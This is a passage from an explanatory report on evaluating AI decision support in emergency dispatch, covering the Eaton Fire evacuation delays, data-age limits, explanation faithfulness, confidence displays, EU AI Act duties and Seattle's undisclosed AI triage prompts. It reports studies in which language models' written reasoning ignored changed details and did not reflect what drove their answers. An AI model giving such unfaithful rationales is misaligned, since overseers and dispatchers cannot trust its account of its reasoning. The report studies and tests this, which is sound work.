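| Total | 12:55 to 3:25 a.m. | 150 |

Old data explain only part of this delay. A sheriff's unit reported the 12:55 fire at the time, and the report was on the radio by 12:57. Citygate Associates think conditions on the ground looked no different from those in the east, where houses had burned without setting off a wider conflagration. The commanders had recognised the danger 67 minutes before the orders went out. At 2:33 a.m., 52 minutes before the orders, a police officer reported an entire block on fire west of Lake Avenue.

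Residents were also relying on old information. "The fire is moving east," a fair description earlier in the evening, had become a popular phrase on social media. LA County reports that it made some people in Altadena and west of Lake Avenue reluctant to leave.

Citygate Associates concluded that there was "no failure" by the commanders to request the orders sooner. The main fire front did not cross Lake Avenue until about 5:00 a.m., so the orders came before the front arrived, but after houses ahead of it were already burning. The county had hired the firm at the request of its fire department, whose decisions the firm was reviewing. WBHM's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* reports that the earlier review was less favourable, blaming delayed warnings on a lack of resources and outdated alert policies.

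It is also unclear whether the commanders had an earlier warning. Fire department staff in the field recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that evacuation orders should cover the foothills as far west as La Cañada, but the commanders did not recall this. An amendment to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) adds that text messages sent minutes after the six-minute call named only two zones, both to the east in Sierra Madre and already under orders. The texts don't confirm the suggestion, but the call could have covered more than they did. If the suggestion was made, the orders followed about four hours later, and old data explain much less of the delay. According to LA County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*, reviews by the governor's office and the state auditor are still under way, as is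 an investigation by the state's attorney general.

Citygate Associates do not mention any AI system in these decisions. Fire analysts do have software that predicts how a fire will spread, but Citygate concluded that it would not have worked that night, because it needs regular observations to correct its predictions and can model burning vegetation but not burning streets. The FireGuard maps might have supplied some of those observations if the commanders had received them, which weakens the first objection. An AI system with only the commanders' information would have had the same gaps in its information.

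### When a recommendation expires

The buffer east of Lake Avenue was a sensible decision at 7:55 p.m. but became less so as the hours passed. A software recommendation ages in the same way, so it needs an expiry time. The simplest rule is that it expires as soon as any input passes its age limit. The table applies this rule to an ambulance recommendation made at 2:00:00 p.m., using invented measurement times and limits.

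| Input | Measured at | Age limit | Expires at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance position | 1:59:45 | 36 seconds | 2:00:21 |
| Hospital capacity | 1:50:00 | 15 minutes | 2:05:00 |
| Road closures | 1:30:00 | 1 hour | 2:30:00 |

The recommendation expires at 2:00:21 unless a new position arrives first. If the recommendation waits in a queue for 8 minutes, as in the earlier example of an overloaded reviewer, the reviewer will be approving a choice based on outdated ambulance positions. The software should recalculate the recommendation when the reviewer opens it.

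The system should also recalculate whenever an important input changes, such as when a crew reports that it is busy. Rerunning the model on the same inputs gives the recommendation a new timestamp but does not update the data, so the expiry time must not change. If two ambulances are almost equally far from the patient, constant recalculation may switch the recommendation between them every few seconds while the dispatcher is trying to read it. A centre can prevent this by requiring the new choice to be better by a set margin, such as 30 seconds of driving time, and by keeping the choice fixed once the dispatcher has confirmed it.

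When a recommendation expires and no newer data are available, the screen should show which input is too old and by how much, so that the dispatcher can phone the hospital or ask the crew for its location. Removing the recommendation without explanation would leave the dispatcher wondering whether the software had failed.

In a fire, the equivalent is to send a lookout or enlarge the evacuation area. The extra distance should cover at least

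speed of the fire × (age of the data + time to issue the order).

If the data are 45 minutes old and orders take 67 minutes, as the Eaton orders did, a front moving at 2 km/h will advance about 3.7 kilometres (2 × 112 ÷ 60) before anyone starts preparing to leave. Evacuating a wider area puts more people on the roads and may make them less willing to obey the next order. In January 2025, the county had no policy of warning the zones next to those under evacuation orders, although commanders sometimes did so.

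During the Eaton Fire, an expiry rule could have made somebody ask when anyone had last seen the western slopes, though it would not have shown the commanders where the fire was. Citygate Associates recommend giving the job of asking such questions during very dangerous fires to a specialist with no command duties to distract them. The specialist would advise commanders on whether their strategy was still working and identify necessary alerts far in advance.

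### Replaying incidents with delayed data

To set its limits, a centre needs to know how much old data harm its own recommendations, which it can measure by replaying past incidents. It first runs the software with the data available at the time of each decision, then delays one input by a known amount and runs the software again. For each incident, it records whether the recommendation changed and whether it became wrong. The invented results below are for 1,000 ambulance dispatches with delayed vehicle positions. A recommendation is wrong if another free ambulance would have arrived sooner.

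| Added delay | Changed | Right choice became wrong | Wrong choice became right | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 30 seconds | 40 | 18 | 4 | 74 |
| 2 minutes | 130 | 85 | 9 | 136 |
| 10 minutes | 390 | 290 | 20 | 330 |

The count of changed recommendations overstates the harm, because some changes are from one wrong choice to another, or between two ambulances that would have arrived at the same time. A 30-second delay adds 14 wrong choices per 1,000 and a 2-minute delay adds 76. If the centre can accept 20 more per 1,000, it can tolerate the 30-second delay but not the 2-minute one, and it can test delays in between to find the limit.

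The centre should delay each input separately and then several together, since a storm that delays vehicle position updates will probably delay road reports too. It must also keep later corrections out of the replay. If somebody entered a road closure at 3:00 p.m. and backdated it to 2:00, the software should not have it when the replay reaches 2:30.

A replay is most reliable for the first decision in an incident. If the software picks a different ambulance from the one that went, the rest of the log no longer shows what would have happened, and the centre has to simulate events from that point on. A replay also leaves out the dispatcher, who might have noticed that an ambulance had not moved for 10 minutes and called the crew.

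The two randomised dispatch trials did not test this, because they varied whether dispatchers saw the advice, not how old its inputs were. In their review, Liu and colleagues found limited verification and validation of decision algorithms. They also scored each study on how fully it reported safety measures. They list latency, false alarms, missed detections, availability and recovery time as examples, but not data age.

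The Eaton Fire would make a good test case because the FireGuard maps carry timestamps. Researchers could give an evacuation model each map without delay, repeat the run with delays of 15, 45 and 90 minutes, and note when the model first recommended evacuating the area west of Lake Avenue in each run. If it did so well before 2:18 a.m. even with a 45-minute delay, late maps would still have been worth sending to the command post. The researchers would also have to test other fires, including some that never reached a town, because a model that always recommends evacuation would pass the Eaton test with any delay.

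## Assessing explanations and confidence displays

People use the word "explanation" for several kinds of display that serve different purposes. One kind shows the dispatcher which input is too old, which gives them a reason to doubt the advice. The table shows what each kind might look like when software flags a possible cardiac arrest.

| Kind | What the screen might show | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
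| Words or features behind the score | "Gasping" and "blue" highlighted in the transcript | Dispatcher, supervisor |
| Source and time of the data | "Caller's words, 14:02:10 to 14:02:55" | Dispatcher, investigator |
| Similar past cases | "4 of the 20 most similar calls were cardiac arrests" | Supervisor |
| Written rationale | A paragraph from a language model | Supervisor, investigator |
| Confidence indicator | "High confidence", or a coloured mark | Dispatcher |

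A dispatcher has only a few seconds to read the display while talking to a caller, so they can use little more than a confidence mark and two or three highlighted words. A supervisor who reviews calls a week later can compare hundreds of explanations, and might find that most false alerts come from one phrase, such as "out cold". An investigator who examines a call months later needs to know what the dispatcher saw, which requires a saved copy of the display because a retrained model may explain the same call differently.

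In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked emergency doctors and surgeons at an American children's hospital what a tool for blood transfusion decisions should show. Of the 19 who replied, 17 wanted the recommended action, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would need a transfusion, and 15 wanted the patient information the tool had used. Only three wanted to know how the developers had built the model, and only three wanted to know how well it performed. The sample is small (24% of those invited), but these preferences make sense for people in a hurry. An investigator would probably care most about the model's development and performance.

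A centre can test whether each of these displays reflects what the model computed, whether users understand it, and whether it helps them reject wrong advice without rejecting correct advice. It can also measure how many seconds the display adds.

### Whether the explanation reflects the model

A simple model that adds, say, 3 points for "not breathing" and 2 for "blue" needs no separate explanation, because anyone can read the reasons from the points. A neural network like Copenhagen's does far too much arithmetic for a person to follow, so a second program has to estimate which words mattered. A common one, LIME, gets the network's scores for many slightly altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results.

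The simple model that LIME fits to explain a prediction may misrepresent the original model. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a study of three networks that each classified brain scans for Alzheimer's disease with over 82% accuracy. LIME marked partly different brain regions for each network, and it is unclear whether the networks or LIME caused the differences. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of Australian critical-care clinicians, addresses the related problem of two methods explaining the same prediction differently.

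A centre can check highlighted words by deleting them and running the model again:

faithfulness gap = mean fall in score after deleting highlighted words − mean fall after deleting as many random words.

Suppose the model gives a call a 70% probability of cardiac arrest and the screen highlights "gasping" and "blue". Removing those two words lowers the probability to 20%, a drop of 50 percentage points. Removing two random words lowers it to 68%, a drop of 2 points. The 48-point difference shows that the highlighted words influenced the prediction. A difference near zero over many calls would mean that the highlighted words affect predictions no more than random words do.

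*TRIAGE* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a system that predicts patients' risk from repeated medical measurements and writes a rationale. For 1,000 patients, the developers erased either the measurements that the rationale cited or the same number at random. Random erasure hardly changed the predictions, but erasing the cited measurements changed them more and more, until agreement with the original predictions fell below chance. This is good evidence that the predictions depended on the cited measurements. But a rationale that only listed the most abnormal readings might also pass, since most models would rely on those, so the test doesn't show that the model reached its predictions through the reasoning in the rationale.

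Other language models have done much worse. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinically important details in medical exam questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning changed too. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers replaced "acute" with "chronic", Llama 3.1 still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 open models, an average of 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the reasoning, which did not mention the new detail.

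Keeping the answer was usually correct. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A model might also have processed the new detail but left it out of its written reasoning as unimportant. Still, the written reasoning seems to have contributed little to the answers. The stronger evidence for this is that accuracy hardly changed when the researchers corrupted the reasoning or asked for an answer without any.

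A low score on this measure is not always good either, because a model can get one by changing its answers often, for good reasons or bad. The model Meditron ignored only 26% of the edits, but it answered just 24% of the questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

The test used exam questions rather than emergency calls, and the 11 models were small by 2026 standards. Xu and colleagues also tested three commercial models but could not see their reasoning, so the 72.9% does not cover them. A centre should repeat the test on its own system. For example, it could change "he's breathing" to "he's barely breathing" in a recorded call and check how the rationale treats the change. Asking the model to check its own rationale is not enough. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives one example in which GPT-5.1 identified its reasoning as incomplete and another in which GPT-5 did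 not.

Explanations should also be stable. *AI Triage in Primary Care*, which proposes standards for software that sorts patients for family doctors, says that near-identical inputs should not produce inconsistent rationales. If a system gave different reasons for its recommendation depending on whether a caller said "he isn't breathing" or "he's not breathing", a dispatcher would rightly doubt both explanations.

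### Whether the dispatcher understands it

A faithful explanation can still mislead users. Hildt describes an "interpretability gap" in which highlighting shows which words raised the score but not why, and users fill in a reason from their own knowledge. A dispatcher who sees "cold" highlighted may assume that the model detected a sign of shock, when the caller was describing the kitchen floor.

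To measure how well dispatchers understand the software, a centre can ask them to predict what the software would do if one detail changed, such as whether an alert would still have appeared if the caller had said "pale" instead of "blue". The centre then compares the share of correct predictions between dispatchers who saw explanations and those who saw only alerts. If the shares are 85% and 60%, dispatchers learned something about the model from the explanations. This doesn't show that they will make better decisions, and Mastrianni and colleagues cite research in which such prediction tasks gave misleading results about a tool's usefulness.

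Even a plain label can confuse people. One doctor whom Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed asked about a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

Users may also skip the explanation. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) spent much less time on the AI's suggestion and explanation when the suggestion matched their first choice. Those who failed the attention checks seem to have taken the task seriously but not read the explanations closely. Skipping the explanation saves time when the user and the software are both right, but when both are wrong, the user can miss text that might have revealed the mistake. If the software misses an emergency and issues no alert, it gives the user no explanation to check.

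### Whether it helps people reject only the wrong advice

An explanation can make people agree with the software more often without helping them tell right advice from wrong. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40% | 30% |
| Correct responses per 1,000, if 80% of advice is right | 720 | 780 |
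| Correct responses per 1,000, if 18% of advice is right | 472 | 408 |

With the explanation, dispatchers accept 10 percentage points more of the right advice and 10 more of the wrong. A useful measure is

discrimination = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted.

This difference is 80 − 60 = 20 points without the explanation and 90 − 70 = 20 with it, so the explanation only makes people more likely to follow the tool, whether it is right or wrong. In a trial of a tool that is usually right, decisions would still improve, and the vendor could credit the explanation. If only 18% of alerts were right, as in Copenhagen, the same explanation would make decisions worse.

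In the experiments in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), different explanations changed how much people relied on a prediction but not how accurate their decisions were. People followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, most clearly when they saw no explanation. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong. Higher stakes made them deliberate longer and, if anything, rely more on wrong advice. Neither result comes from emergency work, but the second is a reason not to assume that dispatchers will check advice more critically because lives depend on it.

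Neither users' opinions of explanations nor their trust ratings can replace this test. All the cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* thought explanations made a decision tool more valuable, but they also said trust grows with experience of the tool.

### How many seconds it costs

The delay from an explanation is the difference in median time from advice to decision with and without it, on comparable cases. This delay increases the review time in the earlier formula for time gained. A 60-word rationale takes about 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If 18% of alerts are right, a dispatcher spends about 84 seconds reading 5.6 rationales for each real cardiac arrest. Three highlighted words might take 2 seconds to read.

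An explanation can also save time. If the screen highlights "not breathing" but the dispatcher clearly heard "now breathing", they can dismiss the alert without asking the caller again.

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explanations. It reports that explanations, particularly several at once, increased mental load in some studies and slowed people down in others. In the experiment on persuasive explanations, people took much longer to respond to the most persuasive version, even though timing started only after the full text had appeared. A centre should include reading time in its own measurements.

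A centre has to report decision time together with decision quality, because a quick decision may be careless. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists studies that measured three things a centre needs to know: seconds to decide, how far people moved towards the advice, and how often explanations led them to right or wrong decisions.

### Experiments under time pressure

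Mastrianni and colleagues ran an experiment with 35 surgery, emergency and critical-care clinicians from six American hospital systems. Participants listened to reports on 12 injured children, based on real cases, and decided whether each needed blood or brain surgery. The reports averaged about 91 seconds, and participants had until 30 seconds after each one ended to decide. In some cases they had no help. In others, a screen summarised the findings as they came in, and in half of the cases it also gave a recommendation at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

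The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no help (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). They were 1.26 times as high with the summary alone, which could be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the two displays was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding the recommendation improved decisions. Neither display slowed people down.

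Another reason for caution is that part of the recommendation's apparent benefit may be due to chance. In a third of the decisions with a recommendation (134 of 408), participants answered and moved on before it appeared. In the other 274, only 16 answers changed from wrong to right after it appeared. The screens were identical in the recommendation and summary-only conditions until the end of the report, yet final answers that participants chose before then were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% with the summary alone. The 64% excludes wrong early answers that participants later corrected, but there were too few of these to explain the whole difference.

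In about half of all decisions, participants gave a first answer before hearing any findings from the hospital examination. If advice arrives after that first answer, people will get to its explanation even later.

Time pressure also affects how people use advice they do see. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that seem to conflict. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and extra time helped them reject wrong predictions. In the other, people decided first, and extra time made them more willing to accept the AI's advice. Both results could be explained by people in a hurry staying with whatever came first. Copenhagen's dispatchers were already forming a view of the call when an alert appeared, so time pressure might have made them more likely to keep that view. However, the participants in those experiments were not specialists.

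Hou and colleagues cite a related finding that people rely more on AI suggestions when they have had little time to look at the case first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on computer-assisted pathology, time pressure raised a normalised score for reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54. The rise was modest, and the 28 participants were examining tissue images without also having to question a frightened caller. A centre should test explanations on simulated calls at realistic speed, because staff on a busy shift may not read a display that worked in a quiet room.

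### The debate over Copenhagen's unexplained alerts

Amann and colleagues (2022) used Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts to compare the arguments for adding explanations and for relying on validation, or proof that the system works. They drew on four online workshops, each with 8 to 29 participants. Two of the authors had initiated the system, so they knew it well but were not independent of it.

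Amann and colleagues argue that highlighting the words behind an alert would let dispatchers combine the model's sensitivity with their own judgement. A dispatcher might see that a phrase they had dismissed early in the call had become important, or that the alert rested on something trivial. Without this explanation, they argue, a dispatcher who disagrees with an alert can only follow it or ignore it, and the software then steers the decision instead of supporting it.

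Advocates of validation argue that explanations may misdescribe the model, that users may mistake a correlation for a cause, and that extra information can make errors harder to spot. A vendor could even design explanations to make a poor system look trustworthy. On this view, dispatchers need good evidence that the alerts work for the whole population, including callers with strong accents, and training in what the accuracy figures mean. However, Amann and colleagues point out that dispatchers in a trial have to act on the alerts before the trial has shown that they are reliable enough to act on.

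They conclude that if sound, validated and easily understood explanations were available, there would be no valid argument against including them. But they oppose a general legal requirement for explanations, and say that adding them does not justify skipping clinical validation.

Hildt calls the two positions the "Explanation View" and the "Validation View" and reaches a similar conclusion from four medical examples, including Copenhagen. She expects the need for explanations to be greatest when a tool is new and to decline once people have established its accuracy and monitor it regularly. In an emergency call, any explanation would have to appear instantly, and the dispatcher would have to see at a glance whether it was plausible. She also notes that dispatchers seem to have trusted the system too little, although an unexplained system used under time pressure might have been expected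 to make them trust it too much. Explanations could make over-reliance worse by giving wrong advice more authority.

Hildt stresses that no study has investigated why dispatchers seemed to disregard the alerts. One plausible cause is that the alerts came without explanations, but the trial's counts show little sign that dispatchers disregarded them.

Dispatchers could ask the caller whether the patient was breathing, which gave them evidence from outside the model. The claim that they could only obey or ignore an alert is therefore also too strong. Highlighted words can't provide such evidence, because the dispatcher has already heard them, but they can reveal speech recognition errors.

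A Copenhagen dispatcher could learn from validation that about four in five alerts were false, but not which ones. Explanations could help identify the false alerts if those rest on visibly worse reasons than the true ones. Highlighting "unconscious" and "blue lips" would not help the dispatcher distinguish them if those words trigger both true and false alerts.

A centre can test whether highlighting the trigger words helps dispatchers without experimenting on live calls. It could show them the transcripts of 200 recorded alerts, half with the trigger words highlighted, and ask which were real cardiac arrests. If highlighting doesn't improve their answers, it is unlikely to help during a call. The designers would also have to decide when the highlights should stop updating, because dispatchers couldn't read them if they changed every second with the model's output.

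### The confidence indicator in Sweden

The Swedish tool for choosing between waiting patients put a mark beside the recommended patient, red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was low. Spangler and colleagues used pilot data to set the threshold so that about half of the patients would fall into each group. Dispatchers could click for more detail about the risk assessment.

Dispatchers complied with high-confidence advice 81.7% of the time and low-confidence advice 80.3% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the confidence signal was valid, since following every recommendation would have produced the correct choice in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones.

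At first sight, dispatchers lost little by ignoring the colours. Unaided dispatchers chose correctly in 62.5% of situations overall, so even the low-confidence advice was probably worth following. But the published totals suggest that the colours could have helped them decide when to override. Let *h* be the share of situations with high confidence. The model's choice was right in 72.2% of all situations, so

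78.5*h* + 67.4(1 − *h*) = 72.2, which gives *h* = 0.43.

Spangler and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would have been 71.8% if the model had decided the high-confidence cases and dispatchers the rest. If *x* is the dispatchers' accuracy in low-confidence cases, then

0.43 × 78.5 + 0.57*x* = 71.8, which gives *x* = 67%.

Since dispatchers were right in 68.3% of situations overall, they must have been right in about 70% of the high-confidence ones.

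| | High confidence (red) | Low confidence (orange) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| Model's choice right | 78.5% | 67.4% |
| Dispatchers' final choice right (estimated) | 70% | 67% |

Overrides therefore lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the mark was red and by less than 1 when it was orange. If dispatchers had overridden only orange marks, overall accuracy would have been about 3.5 points higher. These estimates are approximate because they come from rounded figures and an analysis that the researchers added after the trial.

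Several things could stop a valid signal from changing behaviour. Dispatchers may have misread it, because red usually means danger in an emergency centre, and a red mark could suggest a sicker patient rather than higher model confidence. The colours also didn't show how much more often the high-confidence advice was right. Dispatchers could hardly have learned this from experience, since the advice arm produced only about 14 situations a month across all staff, and the patients' vital signs came later from ambulance crews and hospitals. Dispatchers also talked to the same nurses before deciding, whatever the colour, and the nurses may have given equally persuasive reasons for an override.

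The trial may also have missed a real effect. With 660 situations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in compliance runs from about −5 to +7 percentage points.

A confidence display seems to have worked better in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, a trial in which 30 pharmacists checked medicines. AI that showed its uncertainty sped up the pharmacists' decisions and protected them against bad advice to approve a wrong medicine. AI that did not show its uncertainty slowed them down, and its bad advice made them less accurate. The pharmacists each completed about 170 checks, far more practice than a Swedish dispatcher would have had in months. They could also look at the medicine, whereas the dispatcher had never seen the patients.

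A centre that has checked the calibration could show confidence as a plain frequency, such as "right in 78 of 100 similar cases", instead of colours. It should then test the display separately from the advice. Dispatchers in the Swedish trial saw both or neither, so we can't tell from it what they would have done with the same recommendations and no colours.

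## Legal duties, records and public accountability

Nearly all the measurements described so far are optional for centres. In the European Union, some will become legally required in December 2027. American centres have more advice than binding rules. Seattle's fire department used AI on live medical calls for more than two years without telling callers.

### Which systems are high-risk in Europe

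The main duties in the EU AI Act of 2024 apply to systems classed as high-risk. Under point 5(d) of Annex III, these include AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency crews or set dispatch priorities, or to triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for public comment in May, give examples.

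| System | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alert that a caller may have a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | Helps to classify the call |
| Software that finds urgent calls in a queue | High-risk | Separates life-threatening calls from others |
| Wildfire model that recommends where to send staff | High-risk | Helps to decide dispatch |
| Transcription that picks out keywords | Outside point 5(d) | Does not evaluate the call |
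| Flood or wildfire forecast | Outside point 5(d) | Has no link to dispatch |
| Weather-risk data for a commander who sets priorities | Exempt | Only prepares the decision |
| Map of casualties at the scene | Exempt | Presents facts without ranking patients |

The first example closely resembles Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts. It is high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do, because the European Commission holds that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. A vendor therefore can't avoid the duties that apply to high-risk systems by adding a button for the dispatcher to confirm each recommendation.

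Keyword highlighting can be hard to distinguish from an alert. Software that highlights "cardiac arrest" in a transcript, as in Sumter County, would seem to fall outside point 5(d), but the draft counts as high-risk a police system that extracts keywords to judge how urgent a call is. If call-takers send a crew whenever the highlighted word appears, the highlighting software does much the same job as the police system, and its vendor has an obvious reason to describe it as transcription. Splitting the product into modules should not help the vendor avoid the high-risk category, because the Commission would treat linked modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision.

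Wildfire cameras are another borderline case. Under the draft, a system that warns of a fire before anyone calls is high-risk only if its specific purpose includes deciding when or where to send crews. A camera network might not be high-risk at first but could become so once its alerts began to trigger dispatch.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) give late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons for the delay. Triage software that counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment falls instead under the product-safety rules, which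 apply from 2 August 2028.

The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. As adopted in 2024, however, it requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030. A public emergency centre that buys an alert system in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before these duties apply.

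### Logs, oversight, accuracy and monitoring

Four articles of the Act matter most to an emergency centre. The first three apply mainly to the vendor, which the Act calls the provider.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the article lists what the log must contain, including the identity of the people who checked each result. It has no such list for emergency calls, so vendors and centres have to decide which fields to log themselves.

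Article 14, on human oversight, says the design must enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These powers match most of the conditions for effective review, but the article sets no minimum time for a check and no maximum workload, so a dispatcher could have all of these powers without the time to use them.

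Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It sets no minimum figure and doesn't specify which measures to use, but the vendor must state the system's accuracy and the relevant measures in the instructions. A centre should ask for both sensitivity and positive predictive value, because a system with high specificity can still produce many false alerts, as happened in Copenhagen.

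Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the centre, which must:

- follow the instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the vendor and the authorities if it may present a risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
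- tell its staff before it uses a high-risk system at work
- tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

The last duty is awkward for an emergency centre, and the article doesn't specify how to meet it. A five-second recorded notice would delay every caller, including those reporting that someone has stopped breathing. A notice on the centre's website would cause no delay, but few callers would have read it.

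Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems, including those for emergency calls. The Omnibus allows deployers, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity or disability when they need it to detect bias. It also softened the general duty to train staff about AI, so organisations must support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure it. The separate requirement for competent overseers in Article 26 is stricter.

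### Rules and advice in the United States

The White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It requires federal agencies to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The precautions include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and trained human overseers. The memorandum could cover wildfire dispatch by the US Forest Service, but it doesn't bind the cities and counties that run most 911 centres. It is also easier to change than a statute, and the 2024 memorandum it replaced was only about a year old.

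CISA addresses those centres directly, but its guidance is only advisory. It recommends a risk assessment, an AI implementation plan, a data inventory, encryption, and access only for people who need it. It also warns that an outside company may process the data, and that attackers may use deepfakes or false caller identities. The security advice is sensible, but a centre could follow all of it without finding out how often its software is wrong or what dispatchers do with the recommendations.

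State laws that don't mention 911 can still apply to it. A general AI law that took effect in Texas in January 2026 requires government bodies to tell people when they are interacting with AI. This requirement would cover a voice agent on a non-emergency line, but it is less clear whether it would cover software that listens silently while the caller talks to a person.

| Source | Whom it binds | Main demands |
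|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Vendors and centres in the EU | Logs, oversight, stated accuracy, monitoring |
| M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, oversight |
| CISA's advice | Nobody | Planning and data security |
| Texas AI law | Government bodies in Texas, among others | Disclosure to people who interact with AI |
| Seattle's surveillance ordinance | City departments | Review of technology that observes or analyses people |

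### Seattle's nurse line before the AI prompts

Seattle's nurse line opened in February 2022. The Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected its dispatchers to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 callers with minor problems to the line each year. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line from Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the patient to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance.

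Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports that when the line opened, the department changed AMR's contract so that ambulances ordered by nurses no longer had to meet the city's time standards, and the city stopped tracking them. Later in 2022, a 71-year-old woman whom dispatchers had transferred to the line waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance, despite calling 911 back several times. According to her estate's lawsuit, which AMR settled in summer 2026, she died without receiving care.

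According to the department, AI prompts on live calls began in December 2023, so they played no part in her case. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, wrongly blames the AI for contributing to at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. Her death is evidence about the nurse line and its contract, and is relevant to the debate about AI only because the prompts now steer more callers to the same service.

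### What the prompts changed

The prompts come from Corti, the Danish company that also built Copenhagen's cardiac arrest model. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the software listens to every medical call and displays a message when it classifies a call as one for the nurse line. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, said that the dispatcher keeps "the ultimate authority" and that the department doesn't penalise anyone for ignoring a prompt. Corti's spokesperson said that the software supports clinical judgement and that trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's protocols.

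Nothing in the reporting contradicts these statements. The dispatchers have heard the caller, so they have grounds for rejecting a prompt. But they have little chance to learn which prompts they should reject, because nobody has to tell them if a caller waits hours for an ambulance. Fire chief Harold Scoggins told a city council committee in September that the transferred calls were "now out of our system".

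As Beekman describes them, the prompts also can't catch under-triage by dispatchers, because they don't warn a dispatcher who is about to transfer someone having a heart attack. They can only lead a dispatcher to transfer a caller who would otherwise have got an ambulance, which can reduce unnecessary ambulance journeys.

In a 2024 news release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department corrected this to 32% in May 2026, after Beekman's newspaper, the Seattle Times, began asking questions.

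Even the corrected figure doesn't show how much the prompts achieved. Scoggins has described a rapid rise in calls, which would have increased transfers somewhat anyway. More transfers are also not a benefit in themselves, because a caller with a sprained ankle and a caller with an unrecognised stroke each add one to the total.

Sayre had also hoped that the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line more consistently, but he told a symposium in 2025 that they still transferred calls at different rates. He nevertheless said that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. Neither the increase in transfers nor the variation between dispatchers shows that the right callers went to the nurse line, and the department should have evidence of that before it extends the system to sicker patients.

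In May 2026, Lombard said the department had no metrics to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. The department had not told callers that AI was monitoring their calls, and its website had no disclaimer about it. It could not provide a detailed account of its payments to Corti, which come to about $260,000 a year. Lombard promised to be open from then on.

### How the city responded

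The council's public safety committee questioned the department on 8 September 2026. Officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the AI, but gave no details. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that Scoggins acknowledged a gap in oversight. The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, wants the city to track how long people wait for ambulances ordered by nurses, as some other cities do. Scoggins replied that AMR would have to agree, because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025.

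Tracking these waits would be useful whether or not AI prompted the transfer. It would not show whether the prompts were right, because a four-hour wait may be harmless for a patient with a broken wrist but harmful for one with sepsis.

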